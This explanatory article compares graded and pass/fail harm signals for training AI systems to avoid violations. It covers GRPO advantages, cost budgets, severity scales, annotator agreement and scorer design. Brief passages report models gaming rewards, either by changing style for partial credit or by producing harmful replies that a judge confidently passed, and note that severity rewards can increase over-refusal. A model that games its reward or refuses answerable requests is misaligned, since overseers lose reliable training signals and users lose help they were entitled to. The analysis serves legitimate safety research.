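# Graded and pass/fail harm signals in training AI systems to avoid violations

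## What a harm signal is and how training uses it

A harm signal is a number that rates an AI system's output or action against a rule, such as a ban on helping with weapons or on a robot leaving a marked area. An output or action that breaks the rule is a violation, and training uses the signal to make violations rarer. The number comes from a scorer, which can be a classifier, a second language model with written instructions, or a hand-coded test. A pass/fail (or binary) signal has two values, violation or no violation. A graded signal has several levels or a continuous range. One scorer can supply both. For example, the service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide returns a yes/no flag and a set of category scores for the same text.

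Suppose a user asks a language model for help with something dangerous, and the model writes four replies. The table gives each reply a pass/fail label and a severity, meaning how bad the violation is, on an invented scale from 0 to 7.

| Reply | Pass/fail label | Severity (0–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | no violation | 0 |
| Safe overview of the topic | no violation | 1 |
| Mostly safe reply that leaks a minor detail | violation | 3 |
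| Full harmful help | violation | 7 |

The threshold, the severity at which a reply starts to count as a violation, is 2 here. The severities and the threshold determine the labels, but the severities can't be recovered from the labels, because a small leak and full help get the same label. A refusal and a safe overview also share a label, which may be a good thing, since a scale that scores the overview as worse than the refusal gives the model a reason to refuse.

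In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report harm as 0 or 1 but train on a grade from 1 to 5 "to boost the learning signal". On a harmful request, grade 5 means complete harmful fulfilment. Grade 1 covers both a refusal and a reply with no substantive harmful assistance, so their scale, unlike the invented one above, does not grade the refusal better than the overview. A grade $g$ becomes a reward of $(5-g)/4$. When the model also writes out its reasoning, the final answer counts for three quarters of the reward and the reasoning for one quarter, so a clean refusal after fully harmful reasoning still gets a reward of 0.75.

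### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it to score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with the example of a thermostat that learns to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat's policy is its rule for turning the heater on or off at a given temperature. Its reward, the number that training is meant to raise, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the heater goes on and off at random. Over many trials, the choices that led to reward become more frequent.

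That reward is pass/fail, so rooms at 50°F and 67°F both get 0. A graded reward would be higher at 67°F, so it would favour changes in the right direction even before the room reached the target. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a binary reward as "two flat plateaus with a cliff between them" and a graded one as "warmer" or "colder". It adds that a binary reward is fine for a task that is truly pass/fail, if the model already succeeds some of the time.

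With a language model, the policy is the model itself, the prompt is the situation and the whole reply is the action. The score usually arrives once, for the complete reply. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes one or more replies to a prompt.
2. The scorer gives each reply a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average. The difference is the reply's advantage.
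4. The program adjusts the model so that replies with a positive advantage become more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No step of the cycle supplies a correct reply. The model learns only from replies it wrote, and only from the differences between their scores and the baseline.

A common version of the cycle is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO takes a group of replies to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of a reply is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (a measure of how widely they spread):

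$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of reply $i$ and $G$ is the number of replies in the group. For the four replies above, the pass/fail reward is 1 for no violation and 0 for a violation, and the graded reward is the negative of the severity.

| Reply | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
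|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | +1.03 |
| Safe overview | 1 | +1.00 | −1 | +0.65 |
| Minor leak | 0 | −1.00 | −3 | −0.09 |
| Full harmful help | 0 | −1.00 | −7 | −1.59 |

The graded signal pushes hardest against the worst reply. It has almost no effect on the minor leak, because the leak's reward is close to the group average, which the worst reply lowers. If a second refusal replaced the full harmful help, the leak's advantage would fall to −1.63. The effect of a severity grade in GRPO therefore depends on the other replies in the group. A scale from 0 to 1 with the same relative spacing would give exactly the same advantages. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Under a pass/fail signal, this happens whenever all the replies pass or all of them fail.

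### A budget for harm

The cycle so far has one number to raise. Work on safe reinforcement learning, much of it on robots and vehicles, usually keeps two: a reward for doing the task and a separate cost, which training holds down. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget:

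$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{while} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The expected totals add up the rewards and the costs of all the steps:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\big]$$

In these formulas, $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The cost can either mark entry into an unsafe state or measure the damage done, so the framework works with both pass/fail and graded harm signals.

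The same budget can allow very different behavior depending on whether the cost is binary or graded. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe when its cost per episode averages less than 25. Some of the tasks have a binary cost, for instance whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit. If each step over the limit adds 1 to the cost, a robot can exceed it on up to 24 steps in every episode and still count as safe. In other tasks, the cost grows as the robot goes deeper into a hazardous region, so one deep intrusion can use up as much of the budget as many shallow ones.

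To train under a budget, developers commonly turn the constraint into a penalty. They subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, so that the policy now maximizes $r - \lambda c$. The weight itself moves during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. When the policy overspends, $\lambda$ rises and violations become more expensive. When there is budget to spare, $\lambda$ falls. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as a price.

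Suppose the four replies earn 0, 5, 8 and 10 points for helpfulness, in the order of the table. If the penalty is based on severity, the best reply changes from full harmful help to the minor leak as the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises past 0.5, then to the safe overview at 1.5 and to refusal at 5. With a pass/fail signal of 0 or 1, the best reply changes only once, from full harmful help to the safe overview at $\lambda = 5$. The leak is never the best choice because it receives the same penalty as full help and earns fewer points. Refusal is never the best choice either, because the overview earns more points and also receives no penalty.

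The difference is clearer when the limit allows some violations. If at most one reply in ten may be a violation, the most helpful policy gives the safe overview nine times and full harmful help once. If instead the average severity may be at most 1.2, the most helpful policy gives the overview nine times and the minor leak once. The violation rate is the same in both cases. This result depends on the helpfulness scores, though. If the leak were worth 6 points instead of 8, the most helpful policy under the severity limit would give full harmful help instead of the leak, about once in thirty replies.

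In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought the method to language models, with one learned model for helpfulness and another for cost. Their initial constraint was that no reply to any prompt could have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, and updated the language model and the multiplier in turn. However, the average can stay within its limit while single replies go far beyond it. Kushwaha and colleagues note that in robotics, engineers often enforce a stricter constraint, which must hold at every step, with an external filter that blocks unsafe actions.

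### Severity, probability and density in time

Researchers use "graded", and similar terms such as "continuous" and "fine-grained", for three properties of a signal. One is severity, as in the scale from 0 to 7.

Another is harm probability, a scorer's estimate of the chance that an output is a violation at all. A classifier score of 0.9 doesn't measure how severe the harm is, and Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* gives this warning about its harm probability levels. For example, a mild insult might have a 90% chance of being a violation with a severity of 2, which gives an expected severity of 1.8. A technical reply might have only a 35% chance of being a violation but a severity of 7 if it is one, which gives 2.45. The insult ranks higher by probability but lower by expected severity. Developers who use filters to block content face the same choice of measure. Google's *SafetySetting*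 lets them block on probability alone, which is the default, or on probability and severity together.

Training rewards often blur how severe a harm is with how certain the judge is that there is one. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) state in *Jev-as-a-Reward* that their reward is one minus a judge's probability of harm. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation classifier's score between 0 and 1 as its safety reward and treats a higher score as more harmful, which is right only to the extent that the scores track the amount of harm. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a compliant reply scores 1, "severe or definitive violations" score 0, and borderline, low-severity violations fall in between. Because this scale combines severity with certainty, a middling score could mean a small violation or a doubtful one. AWS's *Score definitions* separates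 severity from the model's certainty, but even there severity means how strongly a text matches the description of a harm category, which differs from how much damage the text could do.

The remaining property is density in time, meaning whether the signal arrives at every step or only at the end. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assigns each state a cost of 0 if it satisfies the safety rule and 1 if it does not, and calls this more fine-grained than a single verdict on the whole episode. Each cost is pass/fail, but their sum counts the violations, so an agent that breaks the rule in 3 states out of 100 does better than one that breaks it in 40, though a single verdict would fail both. A signal can also have many levels but arrive only at the end, as with Latif and colleagues' 1-to-5 grades, which are given once the response is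 complete. *DeepSeekMath* compared a reward at the end of each solution with a reward after each reasoning step, and the stepwise version did better on its mathematics benchmarks. This result supports denser signals but does not show whether a severity scale beats a pass/fail label. An experiment that changes both density and grading at once cannot separate their effects.

### What a choice of signal can change

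A designer choosing between the signals needs to know where the trained policy will settle relative to the threshold. A pass/fail reward is the same everywhere on the safe side, so the policy gains nothing by making a reply safer once it is safely below the threshold. A severity score can keep rewarding every reduction down to 0, which may widen the margin (the distance that the policy usually keeps from the threshold) but increase over-refusal, the declining of requests that the model could have answered safely. However, a graded signal doesn't have to reward reductions below the threshold. In one of the robot tasks of Tomilin and colleagues, the harm signal grows with the robot's height above a limit and is zero everywhere below it.

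The designer also needs to know how a model might game each signal by raising the measured reward without making the improvement it was meant to measure. Experiments on this have had conflicting results. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models to make fewer factual errors and found that scores on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1.4% with a binary reward and by 22.8% with a continuous one. They argue that giving partial credit rewards changes of style. Lee and colleagues trained against harmful replies and found that converting the judge's probability into a yes or no led to more harmful replies that the judge confidently passed as safe. The two studies used different tasks and scorers. Chen and colleagues' two rewards also came from different checking procedures, so the number of levels was not the only difference between them.

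"Fewer violations" needs a definition, because a pass/fail count and a severity total can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose that in a thousand replies each, one model produces ten violations of severity 3 and another produces five of severity 7. The second model has half as many violations but a higher total severity, 35 against 30.

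## Choosing a severity scale and collecting labels

A severity total depends on what each level of the scale means, and the scales in use define their levels quite differently. Microsoft's scale for Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service, runs from 0 to 7 and measures how bad the consequences of showing the content would be. It has separate definitions for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For violence, level 2 covers fictional or real events without very graphic detail, level 5 covers direct instructions for hurting particular people, and level 7 covers praise or support for extreme violence. Users can also get a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges each pair of levels, starting with 0 and 1, into the lower one, so they can't set a threshold between levels 2 and 3.

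A scale written for filtering may not suit training. Microsoft puts detailed instructions for suicide at level 6 and content that glorifies suicide at level 7, but a developer who wants a model to stop giving dangerous help might prefer the opposite order. The same level can also mean different things in different categories. Level 2 for hate includes positive statements about identity groups, so using the raw number as a penalty would train the model to avoid making them.

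*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs, grades harm by its impact and by who would have to respond to it. Minor harm causes slight discomfort, breaks no law and needs only simple personal measures. Moderate harm may injure or kill individuals and needs government or professional help. Severe harm targets groups and needs national or international resources. For example, leaking a friend's phone number is minor, while leaking millions of sensitive records is severe. Such definitions can be hard to apply. Under the dataset's labeling guidelines, advice to beat up a classmate with an iron rod counts as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, although beating someone up is against the law.

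Alibaba's Qwen team uses three classes in its safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines content as "safe" if most applications would consider it safe, "unsafe" if most would consider it harmful, and "controversial" if it is harmful only in some contexts or under some policies. The team calls these severity levels, but the middle class reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful. A reply can be controversial because it is mild, or because reasonable policies differ on something serious.

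Likelihood can mean the chance that an output breaks the rule at all, or the chance that harm would follow from it. Neither Microsoft nor Ji and colleagues include likelihood in their definitions. *MME-Safety* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, also leaves it out and grades harm from 0 to 10 by whether it is reversible and whether it is lethal. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades replies from 0 to 4, partly by how detailed and usable they are. This includes likelihood indirectly, since someone is more likely to act on usable instructions. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", but the two middle levels mean that the annotator is uncertain.

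| Scale | Levels | What a higher level means | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0–7 | worse consequences of showing the content | left out |
| Ji and colleagues | minor, moderate, severe | wider impact, larger response | left out |
| *MME-Safety* | 0–10 | irreversible, then lethal harm | left out |
| Yin and colleagues | 0–4 | more malicious, detailed and usable reply | partly included |
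| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | safe, controversial, unsafe | more policies would call it harmful | mixed with severity |
| Ferrao and colleagues | four levels | annotator more certain of harm | the only thing graded |

Yin and colleagues also found that the probability a moderation model assigns to "unsafe" correlates only weakly with severity, so a developer who wants to train on severity needs severity labels.

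### Levels give an order, not an amount

Severity levels are ordinal: they rank outputs without saying how far apart they are. A 6 on Microsoft's scale is worse than a 3, but the definitions don't make it twice as bad. Averages make sense only on an interval scale, where every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. *MME-Safety* nevertheless reports an "Average Harm Severity", which counts the step from 3 to 4, where harm becomes irreversible, as much as the step from 4 to 5, where it was already irreversible. Training also implicitly assumes equal spacing when it averages raw severity levels within a GRPO group or under a cost budget.

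The assumption can decide which of two policies looks safer. Suppose each policy writes 1,000 replies, 20 of which are violations.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total if levels count 1, 2, 3 | Total if levels count 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Policy B | 12 | 0 | 8 | 36 | 812 |

Both spacings are defensible. Under the definitions of Ji and colleagues, each level calls for the next tier of response, from the individual to professionals to the nation, which suggests equal steps. But severe harm can include mass casualties, in which case counting one severe harm as a hundred minor ones may even be too low. Policy B is safer with equal steps and policy A is safer with the hundred-to-one spacing, while a pass/fail count can't distinguish between them.

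The total can be rewritten to show where the spacing matters:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_k - v_{k-1})\,N_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the value given to level $k$, with $v_0 = 0$ for safe replies, and $N_k$ is the number of replies at level $k$ or worse. For the three levels, $N_k$ is 20, 20 and 0 for policy A and 20, 8 and 8 for policy B. Policy B has fewer replies that are moderate or worse, policy A has fewer that are severe, and which difference weighs more depends on the spacing between the values. If one policy's counts were lower than or equal to the other's at every level, it would do at least as well under any spacing. A developer can check this before choosing any values.

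The formula also shows that a graded label is a weighted combination of pass/fail labels, one for each boundary between levels. The spacing between levels determines the weights.

The spacing between severity levels affects what a model learns as well as how it ranks. In the earlier example of four replies with severities of 0, 1, 3 and 7, GRPO gave the minor leak (severity 3) an advantage of −0.09. If full harmful help counted as 20 instead of 7, the order of the replies would be the same, but the leak's advantage would be +0.37, so training would make the leak more likely.

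### The case for yes-or-no feedback

A pass/fail label keeps only one of these boundaries. The developer doesn't have to choose the spacing between levels, and annotators have only one boundary to learn, but the label doesn't record how far a case is from that boundary. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, illustrate this with an agent whose possible states lie along a line. With binary labels, the agent knows of a group of safe states and a group of unsafe ones, but is uncertain about everything between them. With numbers that change steadily along the line, it can estimate where the safe states end, even if the numbers are noisy. This advantage depends on the numbers being real amounts, but severity levels are only ranks.

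Bennett and colleagues still chose binary labels for their algorithm, SABRE. They say binary feedback is "more natural for humans to provide", but offer no evidence for this. SABRE uses only actions already known to be safe to move the agent towards states where some action's safety is unknown, and collects labels between episodes.

Like Bennett and colleagues, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) say in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that human feedback can often only be binary. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, assumes that the labels depend on a continuous score, with higher scores making a "safe" label more likely. Binary labels can therefore produce a graded estimate of the probability of harm, but not its severity.

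*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a third algorithm, RLSF. The evaluator looks at a stretch of behavior and marks it unsafe if it contains any unsafe moment. Chirra and colleagues argue that labels based on the number of unsafe moments, or on the evaluator's own judgment, would be less consistent. However, a script supplied all the feedback in their experiments, so they did not test this claim on people.

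Chirra and colleagues cite *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) for the claim that people are less consistent with numbers. That study found it easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. This isn't evidence for safe/unsafe labels, because a comparison only shows which of two clips is better, and both could be unsafe. People may even find comparisons harder than safe/unsafe labels when judging harm. In Ji, Liu and colleagues' *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe and only 61% of the time on which answer was less harmful. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement in both cases.

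### What annotator agreement shows

If yes-or-no judgments are easier, people should agree on them more often than on severity. Raw percentages can mislead here, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance can be large. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counselors, a language model graded dialogues from 1 to 5 and two experts judged them harmful or not. When grades of 2 and above counted as harmful, the model agreed with one expert on 86.8% of the dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33. These figures imply that about 80% agreement was expected by chance, because nearly all the dialogues were harmful.

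In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a person and a language model graded the same replies from 1 to 5, and their agreement was higher after the researchers converted grades of 3 and above to "unsafe" and the rest to "safe". It then ranged from 0.81 to 0.84 across Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. This is only limited support for collecting binary labels, because two raters who give the same grade always get the same label after conversion, so merging levels can never reduce the share of exact matches. The person also didn't answer a separate yes-or-no question, which might have been easier or harder than grading.

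Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) got the opposite result with *DisaBench*, a test for disability-related harms. Four annotators rated prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.63. Agreement was between 0.43 and 0.56 on three kinds of severity, and averaged 0.31 on a yes-or-no label for the models' replies. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the graded ratings were for prompts and the binary ones were for replies.

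Kim and colleagues show one way a binary label can create disagreement. Their annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, but the annotators' median ratings varied from 2 to 4. If the pass/fail cut were at 3, an annotator with a median of 2 would pass at least half the prompts, and one with a median of 4 would fail at least half. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) has a similar pattern in binary labels. Two people and a language model gave the same label to 948 of 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103, so this difference alone accounts for at least 58 of the 102 disputed pairs.

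Ji, Hong and colleagues, whose dataset has the most severity labels, report agreement of 82% to 88% between GPT-4, crowdworkers, managers and researchers. They don't separate safe/unsafe labels from severity levels, so these figures can't show which of the two people agree on more. Their annotators also saw GPT-4's suggested labels, which probably raised agreement. None of these studies reports how well the same people agree when they judge both safety and severity for the same outputs. It is reasonable to guess that people find yes-or-no judgments easier, but that guess is a weak reason to choose a pass/fail signal.

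### Where to put the threshold

Suppose two annotators grade the same 200 replies. The rows give the first annotator's grades and the columns the second's.

| | Safe | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 8 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0 | 12 | 18 | 2 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

The raters disagree on 46 replies, always by one level. A pass/fail label records only the disagreements that cross its threshold, which number 16 if violations start at minor harm, 26 if they start at moderate harm and 4 if they start at severe harm. Each of these is a complete reversal between pass and fail. A graded label records all 46, but with equal spacing between levels, each spans only a third of the scale. Together they equal about 15 complete reversals, the average for the three thresholds. The pass/fail label is therefore noisier than the graded label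 when its threshold is hard to judge, and less noisy when it is easy to judge.

A strict policy may well put the pass/fail line between two levels that people find hard to tell apart. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people disagreed most often over whether an output was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and almost never confused the extremes. Ferrao and colleagues found more agreement on which side of the line a prompt was on than on its exact level, because most disagreements on their four-level scale were between neighboring levels on the same side. Even so, kappa was only 0.55 after they reduced the scale to two classes. They had chosen hard prompts, to which a classifier gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65.

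The threshold is also a policy decision, and policies change. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied stricter rules to the *PKU-SafeRLHF* data, labels flipped mainly on borderline replies, which gave facts in a neutral tone but could still help someone do harm. A pass/fail dataset doesn't record which replies are borderline, so a developer with a new policy has to look for them again.

Qwen3Guard has a middle class, "controversial", for examples that a strict policy counts as unsafe and a loose one counts as safe, so the data doesn't need relabeling for either policy. To find these examples, the Qwen team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one model leaned toward the label "unsafe" and the other toward "safe". (The technical report contradicts itself on which mix makes a model stricter.) Each pair of models then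 labeled the other half of the data, and the examples they disagreed on were classed as controversial.

The team tested this on public datasets with different policies, using the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe items and raises few false alarms. On the prompts of ToxicChat, which has permissive labels, a version without the middle class scored 71.1, while the three-class version scored 80.9 in loose mode and 66.2 in strict mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, the score was 86.1 without the middle class, 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode. The gains on model replies were mostly smaller, and on three of the fourteen test sets the two-class version scored slightly higher than either mode. The comparison also favors the three-class version because it can use its better mode on each dataset, so a two-class classifier with an adjustable probability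 threshold would be a fairer baseline.

A scale with more levels can serve more policies. Microsoft's Foundry platform, for example, lets users choose low, medium or high as the lowest severity to flag. Its documentation calls the low setting the "least restrictive", although that setting flags the most content. Recording a threshold as the lowest level that counts as a violation is therefore safer than calling it strict or loose.

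### A procedure for labels

1. **Write a definition for each level, topic by topic.** Yin and colleagues began with seven dimensions, including whether a reply discusses or instructs, whether it affects one person or a group, and whether it warns against the harm or supports it. They then wrote levels for 11 topics. For privacy, discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions level 3 and actionable instructions level 4. Harms of different kinds may need separate scales. Kim and colleagues rate urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person separately, because dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequence and denying someone the vote may pose no immediate danger.

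2. **Have two people label the same sample independently.** They should not see each other's labels or a model's suggestions. The sample needs plenty of borderline cases, since only 60 of the 200 replies in the table help to test the boundary between minor and moderate harm. A separate random sample shows how much people agree on ordinary outputs.

3. **Measure agreement at each boundary.** The most useful figure covers only the replies that both people placed in one of the two neighboring levels. In the table, kappa is 0.59 for safe against minor, 0.13 for minor against moderate and 0.81 for moderate against severe. Over all 200 replies, the boundary between minor and moderate has a kappa of 0.67, because the easy cases hide the problem. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, can hide it too. In *IndicSafe* (2026), weighting raised agreement on misinformation from 0.59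 to 0.71, but a single figure can't show which boundary caused the trouble.

4. **Rewrite the weak definitions, then merge the levels that still fail.** The direction of the disagreements shows which remedy to try. In the table, 14 replies went one way between minor and moderate and 12 the other, so the annotators apparently can't tell the two levels apart. If the split were 25 to 1, one person would be drawing the line lower than the other, and a clearer definition with examples might fix it. The new definitions need a new sample. Levels that people still can't separate should become one.

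Merging doesn't work if the weak boundary is the threshold, because merging would remove the line between violation and no violation. In that case, the designer can move the threshold to a boundary that annotators recognize, or put the disputed outputs in a separate class, as the Qwen team did.

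## Building the scorer that produces the signal

People can label a sample of replies, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every new one. The scorer extends the labels to replies nobody has rated. There are four common ways to build a scorer, and their scores can look alike but mean different things.

| Scorer | What its number means | When it works as a severity |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | chance that the output is a violation | only if worse violations are also easier to recognize |
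| Ordinal classifier | expected level on an ordered scale | if the training labels graded severity |
| Cost model trained on comparisons | how reliably people would call one reply worse than another | roughly, among replies to the same prompt |
| Language model with a rubric | the rubric level that best fits the output | if the rubric grades severity and the model applies it as people would |

### A binary classifier's probability

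A binary classifier learns from outputs labeled "violation" or "no violation". For each new output, it computes an unbounded number, the logit, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training favors confident correct answers, so the probability approaches 1 for any unmistakable violation, whether an insult or bomb-making instructions.

People often mistake such a probability for a measure of severity, as they do with the toxicity score from Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates online comments from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and the score as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment that way. A score of 0.8 therefore means that about eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic, not that it is twice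 as toxic as a comment with a score of 0.4, or more toxic at all. Jigsaw's separate "severe toxicity" score is also a probability.

The logit, like the probability, measures certainty rather than severity. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost equal, while their logits are 4.6 and 9.2, so the logit gives training a larger difference to learn from. But that difference would track severity only if worse violations were also more obvious, and Yin and colleagues found that link to be weak.

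### Ordered levels

An ordinal classifier predicts a level on a scale and takes the order of the levels into account. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, built one to moderate images, requests and replies, using 1.5 million training examples with five levels. The model places each item at a point $r$ on a line and learns four thresholds, $\beta_1 < \beta_2 < \beta_3 < \beta_4$. The probability that the item lies above level $k$ is $\sigma(r - \beta_k)$. The risk score is the expected level, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, which works out as

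$$s = 25 \sum_{k=1}^{4} \sigma(r - \beta_k)$$

If $r$ is 1 and the thresholds are −2, 0, 1 and 3, the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.12, and the score is 58. These probabilities have equal weights, which assumes equal steps between levels, but a developer can change the weights without retraining the model.

The score can only be as meaningful as the levels. For requests and replies, Wang and colleagues derived the levels from the votes of three existing moderation models. At the lowest level all three voted "safe", and at the highest all three voted "unsafe". They ordered the mixed votes by how often such items were unsafe according to existing datasets. For replies, the unsafe rate rises from 6.6% at the lowest level through 29.8%, 48.5% and 76.9% to 96.6% at the highest. The five levels therefore measure how probable harm is, so a petty but obvious violation belongs at the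 highest level.

Wang and colleagues also compared five ways of training the model. The table gives the average F1 score on eleven tests, with the range over three model sizes.

| Training | What the model produces | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | "safe" or "unsafe" | 67.8–68.3 |
| Five-way | one of five labels | 77.9–78.7 |
| Token score | average level, weighted by the probability of each label's words | 79.6–80.9 |
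| Hard ordinal | score from thresholds, trained on exact levels | 79.8–80.9 |
| Soft ordinal | the same, but each training label also counts partly towards neighboring levels | 80.4–81.2 |

Five-way training scored about ten points higher than binary training, but the number of levels wasn't the only difference. The binary version trained only on items with unanimous votes, so its training data had no borderline cases. A fairer binary version would have kept the borderline items and labeled each by majority vote. The other four methods used the same levels, and the differences among them are much smaller. All eleven tests are pass/fail, so they show that graded labels can improve pass/fail decisions, but not that the resulting scores rank violations by severity.

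In a separate check, five people judged which item was riskier in each of 600 pairs. When the scores were at least 50 points apart, people picked the higher-scoring item 96.6% of the time. When the scores were less than 5 points apart, they picked the higher-scoring item in 34.4% of pairs and the lower-scoring item in 28.1%, and called the rest equal. Such small differences can still matter in GRPO, where scores of 50, 51, 52 and 53 give the same advantages as scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Rounding the scores before training removes some of this noise.

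### A cost learned from comparisons

People can also rank replies without using levels. For the cost model of Safe RLHF, from 2023, Dai and colleagues showed annotators two replies to the same prompt and asked which was more harmful. The annotators also labeled each reply safe or unsafe. To turn the comparisons into numbers, Dai and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If the worse reply has cost $C_w$ and the milder one $C_m$, the probability that an annotator picks the worse one as more harmful is

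$$P(\text{worse} \succ \text{milder}) = \sigma(C_w - C_m)$$

Comparisons depend only on the differences between the replies' costs, so adding 10 to every cost would change nothing. They can order the replies but can't show where violations begin, and a cost budget requires that threshold.

The safe/unsafe labels supply the missing point. Dai and colleagues imagine a reply exactly on the boundary and give it a cost of 0. An "unsafe" label then counts as a comparison in which the real reply is worse than the imaginary one, with probability $\sigma(C)$. A "safe" label counts as a comparison in which the real reply is milder, with probability $\sigma(-C)$. With $s = +1$ for unsafe and $s = -1$ for safe, both are $\sigma(sC)$. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

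$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(C_w - C_m) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_m C_m)$$

Suppose both replies are unsafe and the model gives the worse one a cost of 1.5 and the milder one 0.5:

| Term | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | −log σ(1.5 − 0.5) | 0.31 |
| Label of the worse reply | −log σ(1.5) | 0.20 |
| Label of the milder reply | −log σ(0.5) | 0.47 |
| Total | | 0.99 |

If the model swapped the costs, the label terms would add up to the same amount, but the comparison term would be 1.31 and the total 1.99. A plain classifier has only the label terms, so the mistake wouldn't change its total.

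Under this loss, a cost difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator calls the higher-cost reply worse, so the size of the difference reflects how reliably people see a difference, not how much more harmful the reply is. The label terms push the costs of unsafe replies upwards, so a high cost can reflect certainty as well as severity. Annotators compared only replies to the same prompt, so the data don't show whether a cost of 3 for an insult is as bad as a cost of 3 for weapons advice. GRPO can still use these costs because it also compares replies to the same prompt, but a budget for the average cost assumes that costs are comparable across prompts.

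The cost models in Safe RLHF correctly classified 85% to 96% of replies but correctly ordered only 70% to 76% of pairs. The second figure probably overstates how well they ranked violations, because a pair with one safe and one unsafe reply is easier to order than a pair of unsafe ones. The comparisons were also noisy, with crowdworkers agreeing on 66.5% of them.

Over three rounds of training, each with a new cost model, the share of harmful replies to the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. To test whether the comparisons helped, Dai and colleagues ran a version that used a safety classifier's logits as costs. They call its improvement in harmlessness "significantly inferior", but show the result only in a chart, based on GPT-4's judgments. Because logits are continuous and also have a natural zero, this experiment compared two graded signals rather than a graded signal with a pass/fail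 one. It suggests that a graded signal works better when it includes information about which violations are worse.

### Back to a classifier

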